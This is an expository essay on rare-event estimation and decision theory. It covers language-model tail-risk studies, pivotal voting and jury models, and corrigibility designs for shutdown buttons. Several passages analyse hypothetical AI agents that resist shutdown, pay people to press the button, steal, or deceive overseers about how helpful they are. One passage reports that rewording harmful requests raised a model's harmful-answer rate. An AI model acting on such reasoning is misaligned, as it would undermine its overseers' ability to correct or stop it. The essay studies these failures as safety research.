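### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the agent draws simulated samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, that makes the event common. It then corrects for this by giving each sample *x* a weight of P(*x*)/Q(*x*), where P(*x*) is the sample's probability in reality and Q(*x*) is its probability under the proposal. The average weight, counting samples without the event as zero, is an estimate of the event's true probability.

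Suppose a relay has nine springs, each of which breaks with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The relay fails from wear only if all nine break, which has a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>. The simulation instead uses a probability of 0.9 for each spring, so all nine break in about 39% of runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of (0.1/0.9)<sup>9</sup>, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, and 0.39 times that weight is 10<sup>-9</sup>, the true probability. About 160 runs are enough for a typical error of 10%, compared with 10<sup>11</sup> for plain sampling.

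The method works only for causes that the proposal makes common. Suppose saboteurs also break the relay with probability 4 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, and the programmer leaves that figure unchanged in the simulation. Sabotage will almost certainly not appear in 160 runs, so the estimate will be about 10<sup>-9</sup> when the true figure is 1.4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. An estimate 29% too low is accurate enough for most purposes. But sabotage causes 4/14 of failures, so the agent should pull lever B, while in the simulation wear causes every failure. The programmer could fix this by making sabotage common in the simulation too, but would first have to think of sabotage as a possible cause.

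### Experiments with language models

People who test language models (AI systems that generate text) have the same counting problem, because a harmful output too rare to appear in testing may still appear among billions of uses. Their experiments show how accurately people can now estimate rare events, and the relay example shows how accurate an estimate may need to be. If tampering causes one relay failure in ten, misjudging the odds of tampering against wear by a factor of 2.7 is enough to change which lever the agent should pull.

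Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a small model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as scrambled Python code and Spanish text. The target tokens had probabilities between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful. For comparison, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the comparison is rough for the rarest tokens.

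Two of the methods used importance sampling. One adjusts each position in the input separately to favour the target token, and the other takes a guided random walk through whole inputs. Both did better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and estimate the probability from its tail. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

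But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code scrambled so that finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate if one treats the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the importance sampling methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Their best method outside importance sampling splits each recorded internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, turning thousands of real states into billions of artificial ones. It avoids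 zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the path to the event into stages, estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies the results. It did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the pairing method did best because it tends to overestimate.

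A rare-event agent needs accurate estimates of how likely the causes are relative to each other. Overestimating every cause's probability by the same factor doesn't affect its choice, because the factor cancels. If the agent estimates the probability of tampering as zero, it ignores tampering and pulls lever A. If tampering is the rarer cause, a method that overestimates the rarest events most will exaggerate tampering's share of the probability, which pushes the agent towards lever B.

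Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) study a close parallel to the example of the overlooked saboteur in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, further to write secure code, then estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. Their method reverses the effect of this extra training and continues in that direction until failures are common. It measures the failure rate and how fast it is changing there, then extrapolates back to the trained model. With 1,024 labelled samples per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, some of which were below one in 10,000.

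They also applied importance sampling to the same samples. It worked well when failures took a single form. On one of the longer tasks, the altered model had written none of the kinds of failure found in the direct count, and the importance sampling estimate was almost 80 times too low. On another, one rare failure was given a huge weight, and the estimate was 11 times too high. Extrapolation was within about 30% in both cases, but elsewhere one of its estimates was about eight times too low and another was five times too high.

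Estimating a failure rate to within a factor of three is impressive, but it wouldn't be accurate enough for the relay agent. If both probability estimates are off by a factor of three, the odds of tampering against wear could be off by a factor of nine.

*Splitting* methods sample from the original model, so they don't need a proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write many texts at once. At intervals, their program copies unfinished texts that seem to be heading for the event and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the total probability the same. For a story opening that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, their best settings gave estimates that averaged almost exactly the right figure over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the spread between runs was larger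 than the probability itself, so a single run could be far off.

The advantage of splitting was clearer when they widened the definition of a toxic story and reused samples from another opening. Two methods that had tuned a proposal to the original definition underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while most versions of splitting were within about 2%. A designer who discovers a new cause of the trigger event after running the simulations is in a similar position.

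### Estimates that depend on the question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They drew samples from the same model with its internal values shifted towards unsafe answers. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

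They then had another AI reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model. The most effective rewording of one request raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A description that is good enough for a person can therefore leave a probability uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A designer's description of a trigger event may likewise cover situations in which the causes have very different shares.

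Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that testing hasn't yet produced. They measure how likely each test request is to cause the behaviour, then use extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the ten highest results to larger numbers of requests. Using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten in 86% of forecasts about misuse. Across all settings for this task, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. A rare-event agent can't rely on this assumption if its trigger event is unlike anything it has seen.

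*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as answers that run on far too long, without access to a model's inner workings. The researchers use a second model to generate random prompts, then move in stages towards prompts that cause the behaviour. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 trials. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the second model used, because each one generates different prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

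Sampling may not always be necessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of simple neural networks from their structure, without running them on examples, and is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. The paper suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the score, as they do for a counterfactual Oracle. So far the method applies to wide networks with random weights, before any training.

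## Voters whose choice matters only in a tie

Suppose a voter cares only about which of two candidates wins an election. With an even number of other voters, this person's ballot changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Political scientists call such a ballot *pivotal*. In ordinary worlds, the voter may care a great deal who wins but can't influence it. The tie is the trigger event, and it is unriggable as long as one person's secret ballot can't sway the other voters.

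Unlike a worn-out relay, a tie results from other people's choices, which depend on what those people know. A tie can therefore be evidence about which candidate is better, which is what the voter wants to find out.

### How likely a tie is

Let there be 1,000,000 other voters, each of whom independently votes for candidate A with probability *s*. The probability that they tie is approximately

0.0008 · (4*s*(1 − *s*))<sup>500,000</sup>.

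| Support for A | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 51% | 10<sup>-90</sup> |
| 52% | 10<sup>-351</sup> |

A tie is about 7 × 10<sup>260</sup> times as likely at 51% support as at 52%. Suppose A has 52% support if honest, but 51% if A has taken bribes, because a few people know. A voter who doesn't know puts the chance of bribery at one in a million, and wants A to win only if A is honest. Given a tie, the odds are about 7 × 10<sup>254</sup> to 1 that A took bribes. The voter should therefore vote against A, despite being almost certain that A is honest.

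That conclusion requires knowing the two levels of support exactly, which no poll can provide. Suppose instead that support follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, centered on 51% if A took bribes and 52% if not. The probability of a tie is then about one in 57,000 if A took bribes and one in 83,000 if not. A tie raises the odds of bribery by a factor of only about 1.5, so the voter should vote for A. A tie is evidence of bribery in both versions, but the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on how uncertain the voter is about everyone else's votes.

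The effort of voting is a form of leakage, since it lowers the voter's utility whether or not there is a tie. If the chance of a tie is one in 57,000, the result has to be worth 57,000 times the effort to justify voting. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) points out that it is hard to explain why so many people vote if voting takes effort, or why so many abstain if it doesn't. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a constitutional amendment. The trip to the polls can't explain the gap, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there. Fatigue can't explain it either, because Illinois puts amendments first on the ballot.

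### Why an uninformed voter may abstain

Feddersen and Pesendorfer start their explanation with auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease of unknown value, the highest bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the value. A sensible bidder allows for this *winner's curse* by asking what must be true if its bid wins. A voter should likewise ask what must be true if their ballot decides the election.

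In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if its cost turns out to be low. Uninformed voters believe there is a 90% chance that the cost is high. At least one voter knows the actual cost. If all the uninformed voters back the status quo, one of them can be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the cost is low, so the uninformed voter should vote for the alternative too. But if all the uninformed voters switch, each has a reason to switch back.

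Uninformed voters can avoid this problem by abstaining. If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed ballot matters only when exactly one informed person votes. The ballot then either matches that person's vote or creates a tie, which a coin toss settles. Voting for the status quo then produces the wrong result 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time, voting for the alternative does so 45% of the time, and abstaining never does. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the *swing voter's curse*.

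The full model adds partisans, who always vote for their side. Suppose 36% of the electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28% are partisans of the other, and 36% are independents, one in ten of them informed. Uninformed independents making up 8% of the electorate then vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, to cancel the other's advantage. The other uninformed independents, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. In a large election, uninformed independents do this whichever candidate they initially thought better, and the candidate whom a fully informed electorate would choose almost always wins.

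A larger electorate makes a pivotal vote far less likely but doesn't change this pattern, for the same reason that the relay's reliability didn't matter. This holds only if voting has no cost. Otherwise, as the electorate grows, the expected benefit of voting eventually falls below the cost and participation disappears. The curse also affects people who have some information. *Aggregating Information by Voting* lets expertise vary continuously, so that every citizen tentatively favours one policy, and many still abstain.

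### Unanimous juries

In 1998 Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied the same reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and that many votes to convict may be strong evidence of guilt. The rule may therefore protect the innocent less than people usually think.

In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (2022), Anderson, Holt and colleagues worked out the prediction for a jury of 12. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror gets a private signal that is right three times out of four. Each juror receives $4 for a correct verdict, $2 for acquitting a guilty defendant and nothing for convicting an innocent one. A juror should therefore convict only if the odds of guilt are at least 2 to 1.

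If a juror with an innocent signal is pivotal and the other 11 vote according to their own signals, there are 11 guilty signals against one innocent signal. Each guilty signal triples the odds of guilt and the innocent one divides them by three, so the odds are 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000 to 1, and the juror should vote to convict. But if everyone voted to convict regardless of their signals, their votes would carry no information, and a juror with an innocent signal should vote to acquit.

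In the equilibrium between these extremes, jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict 72% of the time. Each vote to convict is therefore only about 1.18 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. Eleven such votes raise the odds of guilt to 6 to 1, and the juror's own innocent signal cuts them to 2 to 1, at which the juror is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. This jury convicts 6% of innocent defendants, compared with 4% if only ten votes are needed. If all jurors followed their signals, a unanimous jury would convict about one innocent defendant in 17 million.

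There is also an equilibrium in which every juror always votes to acquit. No juror is pivotal, so each is indifferent between the two votes. Even perfect equilibrium doesn't exclude this outcome if jurors with innocent signals are more likely than those with guilty signals to vote to convict by mistake.

Real jurors talk to one another before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model. It identifies conditions under which following one's signal is an equilibrium and unanimity does better than any other rule. Having jurors vote in turn does not necessarily make them follow their signals. Anderson and colleagues cite a proof by Dekel and Piccione that the equilibrium for simultaneous voting remains an equilibrium when jurors see earlier votes, because each juror still considers only the case in which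 their own vote is pivotal.

### Ranking the possible ties

With three or more candidates, several different ties could make a vote pivotal. Myerson, in *Large Poisson Games*, provides a way to compare them when the number of voters is itself random, with a Poisson distribution around some expected number *n*. The *magnitude* of an event is the rate at which its probability shrinks as *n* grows. If two candidates expect shares *a* and *b* of the vote, the probability that they tie shrinks roughly as e<sup>μ*n*</sup>, where

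μ = 2√(*ab*) − (*a* + *b*).

Suppose A expects 50% of the vote, B 26% and C 24%. These figures are made up, and the magnitudes follow from Myerson's method:

| Tie for first place | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| A and B | −0.039 |
| A and C | −0.047 |
| B and C | −0.056 |

The last figure doesn't come from the two-candidate formula, because B and C can tie for first only if A also does badly.

With 1,000 expected voters, a tie between A and B is about 4,000 times as likely as one between A and C. With 10,000, it is about 10<sup>36</sup> times as likely. Someone who likes C best and A least should therefore vote for B in a large enough election, however much better C is than B. The ties are ranked like the levels of a lexicographic probability system (LPS), and the expected vote shares determine the order. *Poisson games* states that the ratio of two pivotal probabilities tends to zero or infinity,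 so voters can rank them by importance. The exception is events that differ by only a vote or two, which belong on the same level because the ratio of their probabilities has a finite limit under Myerson's offset theorem.

A voter who is unsure about turnout must also consider that ties are more likely in small electorates. *Information aggregation in Poisson elections* (2022) calls this a "participation curse". If turnout depends on which policy is better, most voters may vote as though they were in the situation with fewer voters. Some equilibria then fail to combine the voters' information, even in large elections.

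### What people do in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the jury theory with groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without a straw poll first. Under unanimity, people with an innocent signal voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory also predicts that larger unanimous juries convict more innocent defendants, but in the experiment that rate fell from 19% in groups of three to 3% in groups of six. A later experiment by Ali and colleagues also found many votes to convict after an innocent signal, whether groups stayed together or changed each time.

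Anderson and colleagues ran their 12-person jury with students. To give each student a signal, the experimenter drew a marble from a cup and showed it to that student privately. Six sessions had everyone vote at once and ten had them vote in turn. After an innocent signal, they voted to convict at these rates:

| Votes needed to convict | Predicted | Voting at once | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
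| All 12 | 72% | 19% | 56% |
| 10 of 12 | 39% | 15% | 35% |

People came closer to the prediction when they voted in turn. Anderson and colleagues found that they were learning from the votes they had seen, so they probably weren't reasoning about being pivotal.

The low rate when everyone voted at once was a mistake, but it cost jurors little. If every juror behaved like the average participant, 11 votes to convict would have put the odds of guilt above 300 to 1, even for a juror with an innocent signal, so that juror should have voted to convict. However, the other 11 would all have voted to convict so rarely that voting to acquit cost the juror only about a third of a cent on average. These figures are calculated from the reported voting rates. An agent that maximises expected utility exactly would still vote to convict, but a person could reasonably not bother to work it out.

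Abstention experiments fit the theory better. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey varied the size of the electorate, the share of partisans and the voters' initial beliefs. Voters acted as if they knew about the curse, though they didn't compensate for it fully, and turnout and margins of victory closely followed the theory's predictions. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro found that adding an explicit ballot option to vote for nobody reduced uninformed voting.

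People can act as the theory predicts without reasoning from the pivotal case. They may abstain because deferring to experts seems polite, or vote to convict because they don't want to be the one person who frees a defendant. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa 2012, published in a journal in 2014) reports an experiment designed to test whether people reason from the pivotal case.

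Each participant voted Red or Blue along with two computers, and earned $2 if the majority matched the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten. Participants knew how many of the balls were red and the rule the computers followed. Both computers saw the ball and always voted Red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted Blue only with a stated probability. A red ball therefore guaranteed a Red majority, so the participant's vote could matter only if the ball was blue. The right vote was always Blue, even with nine red balls in the jar.

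After 45 rounds, 50% of the 58 people who had seen the result of each round and nearly 80% of the 60 who got no feedback still weren't reliably voting this way. Esponda and Vespa asked participants whether their vote could change the majority if the ball was red. Of the 76 who had been voting wrongly, 62 answered correctly, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle, but only five of the 76 then began voting correctly.

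Another 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. Only 22% failed to infer that a split vote meant a blue ball. The rest then had to advise someone who wouldn't see the computers' votes, which required them to imagine a split vote instead of seeing one, and 79% gave the wrong advice.

The difficulty extends beyond elections. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), Esponda and Vespa gave 1,164 people five problems in which their choice mattered only if a certain event occurred, including an election and an auction. Asking people to choose on the assumption that the event had occurred roughly halved the usual mistakes in four of the five problems. Merely pointing out that the choice mattered only in that event had no statistically significant effect in the two problems where they tried it. In *Contingent Belief Updating* (2023), Aina, Amelio and Brütt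 find that information seems less informative to people when they only imagine receiving it than when they have actually received it. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, however, Ward found that many people coped with several variations of the jury game but largely failed at another.

### Other motives, and other people's strategies

Real voters often want something besides the right result. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017) ran laboratory elections with costly voting and found that people voted more when they expected their side to be further ahead. Voters who cared only about being pivotal should vote less in that case. People may also value the chance to decide the result for its own sake. Davenport and Winet report in *Pivotal voting* that the opportunity to tip a group's decision skews how people vote.

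Votes can also have effects without a tie. *Voting as Communicating* considers winners who adjust their policies to the vote totals. Every ballot then shifts policy slightly, which is another case of leakage, and the usual reasoning about pivotal votes no longer applies. Suppose one vote shifts policy by a millionth of the difference between the candidates. If the voter knows that support is exactly 51%, this shift is about 10<sup>84</sup> times as important as the chance of a tie. If the voter instead has the two-point uncertainty from earlier, the chance of a tie is about 18 times as important as the shift.

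Ties are also far more common in laboratory groups than in elections. If six other people each vote for either side with equal probability, they tie 31% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a million. The correct reasoning is the same in both cases, but people have more chances to learn it in small groups. Feedback helped Esponda and Vespa's participants considerably, but a voter in a national election will probably never see a tie. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well people reason about large elections.

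An agent that calculates expected utility correctly doesn't need to consider when its vote is pivotal. In the jar experiment with seven red balls and computers that vote Blue for a blue ball 90% of the time, voting Red earns $1.89 on average and voting Blue earns $1.99. An agent that calculates these averages over every combination of ball and votes will choose Blue. The experiments therefore show a weakness in how people reason and don't count against expected utility.

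But a juror who calculates correctly can still vote wrongly, because what a pivotal vote implies depends on how the other jurors actually vote. If they all convict regardless of their signals, a juror with an innocent signal should put the odds of guilt at 1 to 3. If they follow the equilibrium, the odds are 2 to 1. If they vote as Anderson and colleagues' participants did, the odds are more than 300 to 1. In that experiment, a juror who never made a mistake and assumed the same of the other 11 would have been indifferent between the two votes, even though convicting was clearly better.

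## The bets such agents accept, and designs that avoid them

A rare-event agent can do badly even if all its beliefs are accurate, unlike a juror who votes wrongly because of misjudging the other jurors. Someone who knows which worlds the agent ignores can offer it a bet that loses only in those worlds.

In the button version of Armstrong's design, suppose the device that carries the button's signal has a 10<sup>-100</sup> chance of blocking it. If somebody presses the button, the agent plans as if the device will block the signal. It therefore offers a businessperson a deal in which it makes sure that somebody presses the button. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns. If the device blocks the signal, the businessperson pays the agent ten times that amount. The businessperson agrees because the profit is almost certain, and the agent loses everything.

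If the agent's assets are worth 1 unit, it loses almost exactly 1 unit on average by taking the deal, but it scores the deal at +10. The deal would be fair at the real odds only if the businessperson staked about 10<sup>100</sup> times as much as the agent.

The deal also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, which the design was supposed to prevent. If nobody presses the button, the agent judges the device at its real odds and expects to lose its stake. With a probability *r* of a press, the bet therefore scores 10*r* − (1 − *r*), or 11*r* − 1. This is positive only if *r* is above 1/11 and highest when a press is certain. Anyone who wants the agent switched off could pay it to arrange a press.

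The relay agent is even easier to exploit. Suppose it has $100, and each dollar adds one unit to its utility if the relay fails and nothing if the relay works. Someone offers it a $100 ticket that pays $101 if the relay fails. The agent buys the ticket because it will be a dollar richer if the relay fails, which is the only case it cares about. The seller's expected payout is about a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

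### Whether the bet is a mistake

Buying the ticket is correct by the agent's own standard, because the agent loses $100 where money is worth nothing to it and gains $1 where money is worth something. The ticket is not a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, because it pays if the relay fails. In Armstrong's design, the compensation also makes up for the lost stake, so the agent is no worse off by its own measure after the businessperson has taken everything. The designers asked for an agent that acts as if a rare event will happen, and an agent that believed this would take the same bets.

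But the designers will almost certainly live in an ordinary world, where they have lost the money. The agent would give away passwords, electricity or its own labour on the same terms. How much this matters depends on what the agent controls. An agent that runs a factory could lose a lot. A counterfactual Oracle owns nothing, so outsiders can take little from it, and they have nothing to offer it because its only reward comes from an automated system that they can't top up.

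One remedy is to deliberately add a little leakage. Suppose a dollar is worth 10<sup>-10</sup> units to the relay agent when the relay works. The ticket's expected utility then includes a gain of 10<sup>-9</sup> units from a possible failure and a loss of 10<sup>-8</sup> from ordinary worlds, so the agent refuses it. The agent still pulls lever A unless that costs over $60 more than pulling B when the relay works. But it would also still stake almost $10 to win $1 on a one-in-a-billion failure. To bet at the real odds, it would have to value a dollar equally whether or not the relay fails, and then it would no longer be a rare-event agent.

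### An impossibility proof

This conflict arises well beyond rare-event agents. In 2023, a LessWrong post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, showed that an agent can't always satisfy both of these conditions for an event and a utility function U:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two acts make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
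- **Weak indifference:** if one act has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that act.

The second condition stops the agent from giving up utility just to change the event's probability.

The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who urges the king he visits to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He also charges a fee of 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting. In the table, the first letter of each act is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on:

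| Act | Chance of winning the bet | Utility if the bet wins | Utility if the bet loses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The two conditions rank four pairs of acts:

1. NS beats NN by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Northland either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. SS beats NS by weak indifference. It is better by 0.1 whoever wins, because it avoids the fee.
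3. SN beats SS by sane pure bets, again by 0.8 to 0.1.
4. NN beats SN by weak indifference, again by 0.1 whoever wins.

The ranking returns to NN, so the agent's preferences are circular. Someone could charge the agent a small sum for each swap around the circle, and it would end up with the act it started with and less money.

An ordinary expected utility maximiser avoids the circle by violating weak indifference. It chooses NS or SN and pays the fee, because the courier then makes the agent's bet likely to win. An agent that always gives each victory a weight of one half violates sane pure bets instead. It scores NN and SS at 0.5 and the other two at 0.4, so it saves the fee but bets on the country that will probably lose.

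A commenter translates the story into a shutdown problem. Sending the courier to Northland represents looking dangerous, which will probably lead to a shutdown, and sending him to Southland represents looking safe. A bet on Northland represents building factories that take years to become useful, and a bet on Southland represents work that people can interrupt without loss. The agent with equal weights then either builds factories while alarming its overseers or reassures them while doing only work that it could drop at any moment.

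The same post proves that every utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes leads to a problem of this form. It also applies the result to the 2015 compensation formula, which makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent can seal a bet in a container that stays shut until long after any press, so the bet can't affect the button. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. An agent that wants paperclips accepts the bet no matter how likely a press is.

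### Objections to the two conditions

Several commenters doubted that an agent should satisfy these conditions. One objected to sane pure bets with the example of an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people smarter sooner but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. Nobody presses the button in either case, so an AI that satisfies the condition would release the virus if that option scored higher.

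This is a good reason not to apply the condition to every pair of acts, but it doesn't undermine the proof, which uses sane pure bets only to compare two bets that go to the same country. A narrower condition, covering only side bets that change nothing except who gets paid, would produce the same circle without requiring the AI to release a virus.

Another commenter suggested choosing between NS and SN with a coin toss. The toss has an expected utility of 0.8 and gives each country an even chance of winning. Neither condition ranks any of the four acts above this mixture, so an agent that could toss a coin would have an acceptable choice. But its preferences would still be circular if it had to choose between two of the original acts at a time.

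A third proposal was to make the agent care only about worlds where an "on switch" is on, as a rare-event agent cares only about worlds where its trigger event happens. The reply was that such an agent would risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that its shutdown button will not be pressed.

Some commenters rejected indifference itself. One thought a good agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. Another replied that such an agent would also have an interest in what its users want, and could keep them happy either by being helpful or by deceiving them about how helpful it is.

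*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an alternative to indifference in which the agent treats a shutdown request as evidence. If people ask for a shutdown, the agent should think it more likely that carrying on would be disastrous. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plan is worth 5 units but has a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would subtract 1,000. The plan is worth about 4 on average, so the agent goes ahead. People would ask for a shutdown 90% of the time if the plan were disastrous and 1% of the time if it were fine. After a request, the chance of disaster is about 8%, the plan is worth about −78, and the agent wants to stop.

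Such an agent judges bets at their real odds, weighing rare events, like any others, by their probability and the size of the loss. But the method relies on the agent caring about the disaster and trusting people's judgement. Designers turned to indifference because they couldn't be sure of either.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley keeps a form of indifference but drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

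An agent can lack a preference between two options, in this sense, without valuing them exactly equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they valued pistachio and plain mint equally, they would always choose mint with chips over pistachio. Likewise, a small improvement to a long life doesn't make the agent start preferring long lives.

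Thornley argues that a competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. In one example, an agent wants paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown:

| | Short life | Long life | Chance of a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip | 3 paperclips | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips | 2 paperclips | 90% | 1.8 |

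An expected utility maximiser resists the shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because resisting would leave the agent with one fewer paperclip for either length of its life. This is weak indifference, where the event is that length.

With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule called *Neutrality+*. Let *u<sub>l</sub>*(X) be the expected utility of act X given that the agent's life has length *l*. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

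Σ *u<sub>l</sub>*(X) > Σ *u<sub>l</sub>*(Y),

where each sum covers all those lengths. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but this agent leaves the probabilities out.

Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. Earning $1 now scores 1 if the agent is shut down early and 1 if it isn't, for a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. Waiting is sensible in Thornley's version, where the chance of an early shutdown is 1%. But the agent would also wait if that chance were 99%, even though waiting would then earn an average of three cents instead of $1.

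### How much an improbable lifespan counts

A near-impossible lifespan can therefore have as much influence as a likely one. Suppose an agent will run for one day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a second. Act A is worth 10 if the second day comes, act B is worth 6 if it doesn't, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Unweighted by probability, the totals are 10 for A and 6 for B, so the agent chooses A, although B is worth about 6 on average and A only 10<sup>-8</sup>.

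Designers can prevent this by choosing the scale of utility for each length. Thornley explains that designers can make an agent treat one length as half as likely as another by making an extra dollar at the first length count for as much as 50 cents at the second. If they shrink the scale for two-day lives by a factor of a billion, the agent in the example chooses B.

That scale stays fixed when the probabilities change. If the agent learns that the chance of a second day is now one half, A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 3, but the agent still chooses B. The designers therefore have to guess in advance how likely each lifespan will be in the situations the agent will face.

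Lifespans with a probability of exactly zero drop out of the sum. This can make an agent erratic. With equal scales, the agent in the example would choose A if the chance of a second day were 10<sup>-100</sup> and B if it were zero. Thornley argues that competent agents won't give zero probability to any lifespan under one act but not another. An agent that did so could never learn that it was wrong, and it might bet against that lifespan on any terms. Avoiding such zeros keeps the sums comparable, but it also keeps very long and very strange lives in them. If infinitely many lengths are possible, the designers have to choose the scales carefully for the sums to work.

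The scales also determine how the agent bets. Suppose a test bet wins $1 if the agent runs for its normal time and loses a stake if people shut it down early, which they do one time in ten. At the real odds, any stake below $9 is worth accepting. An agent with equal scales accepts only stakes below $1, so it turns down some good bets. If the designers set the scales at nine to one, the agent bets correctly at these odds. But if the chance of early shutdown rose to one half, it would still risk almost $9 to win $1 and would lose about $4 per bet on average.

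Even so, these losses are limited, whereas Armstrong's agent can lose everything for a trivial gain. Thornley points out another advantage over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents plan as if they will never be shut down. Those agents have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and they make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly stop running before the investments yield a return.

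### What neutrality costs

Ignoring the probability of a shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Honest work leads to an early shutdown 1% of the time, and theft does 99% of the time, so work brings in $100 on average and theft $3. An agent that ignores these probabilities steals, because theft leaves it a dollar better off whether or not it is shut down early.

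Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down and retrain it to value avoiding crime, after which it will choose honest work. This works if people notice the theft and can undo the damage. It protects less well against a single act that does serious harm before anyone responds.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. This is wrong because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that could extend its life to do far more good still chooses the longer life only some of the time, and the loss has no upper limit.

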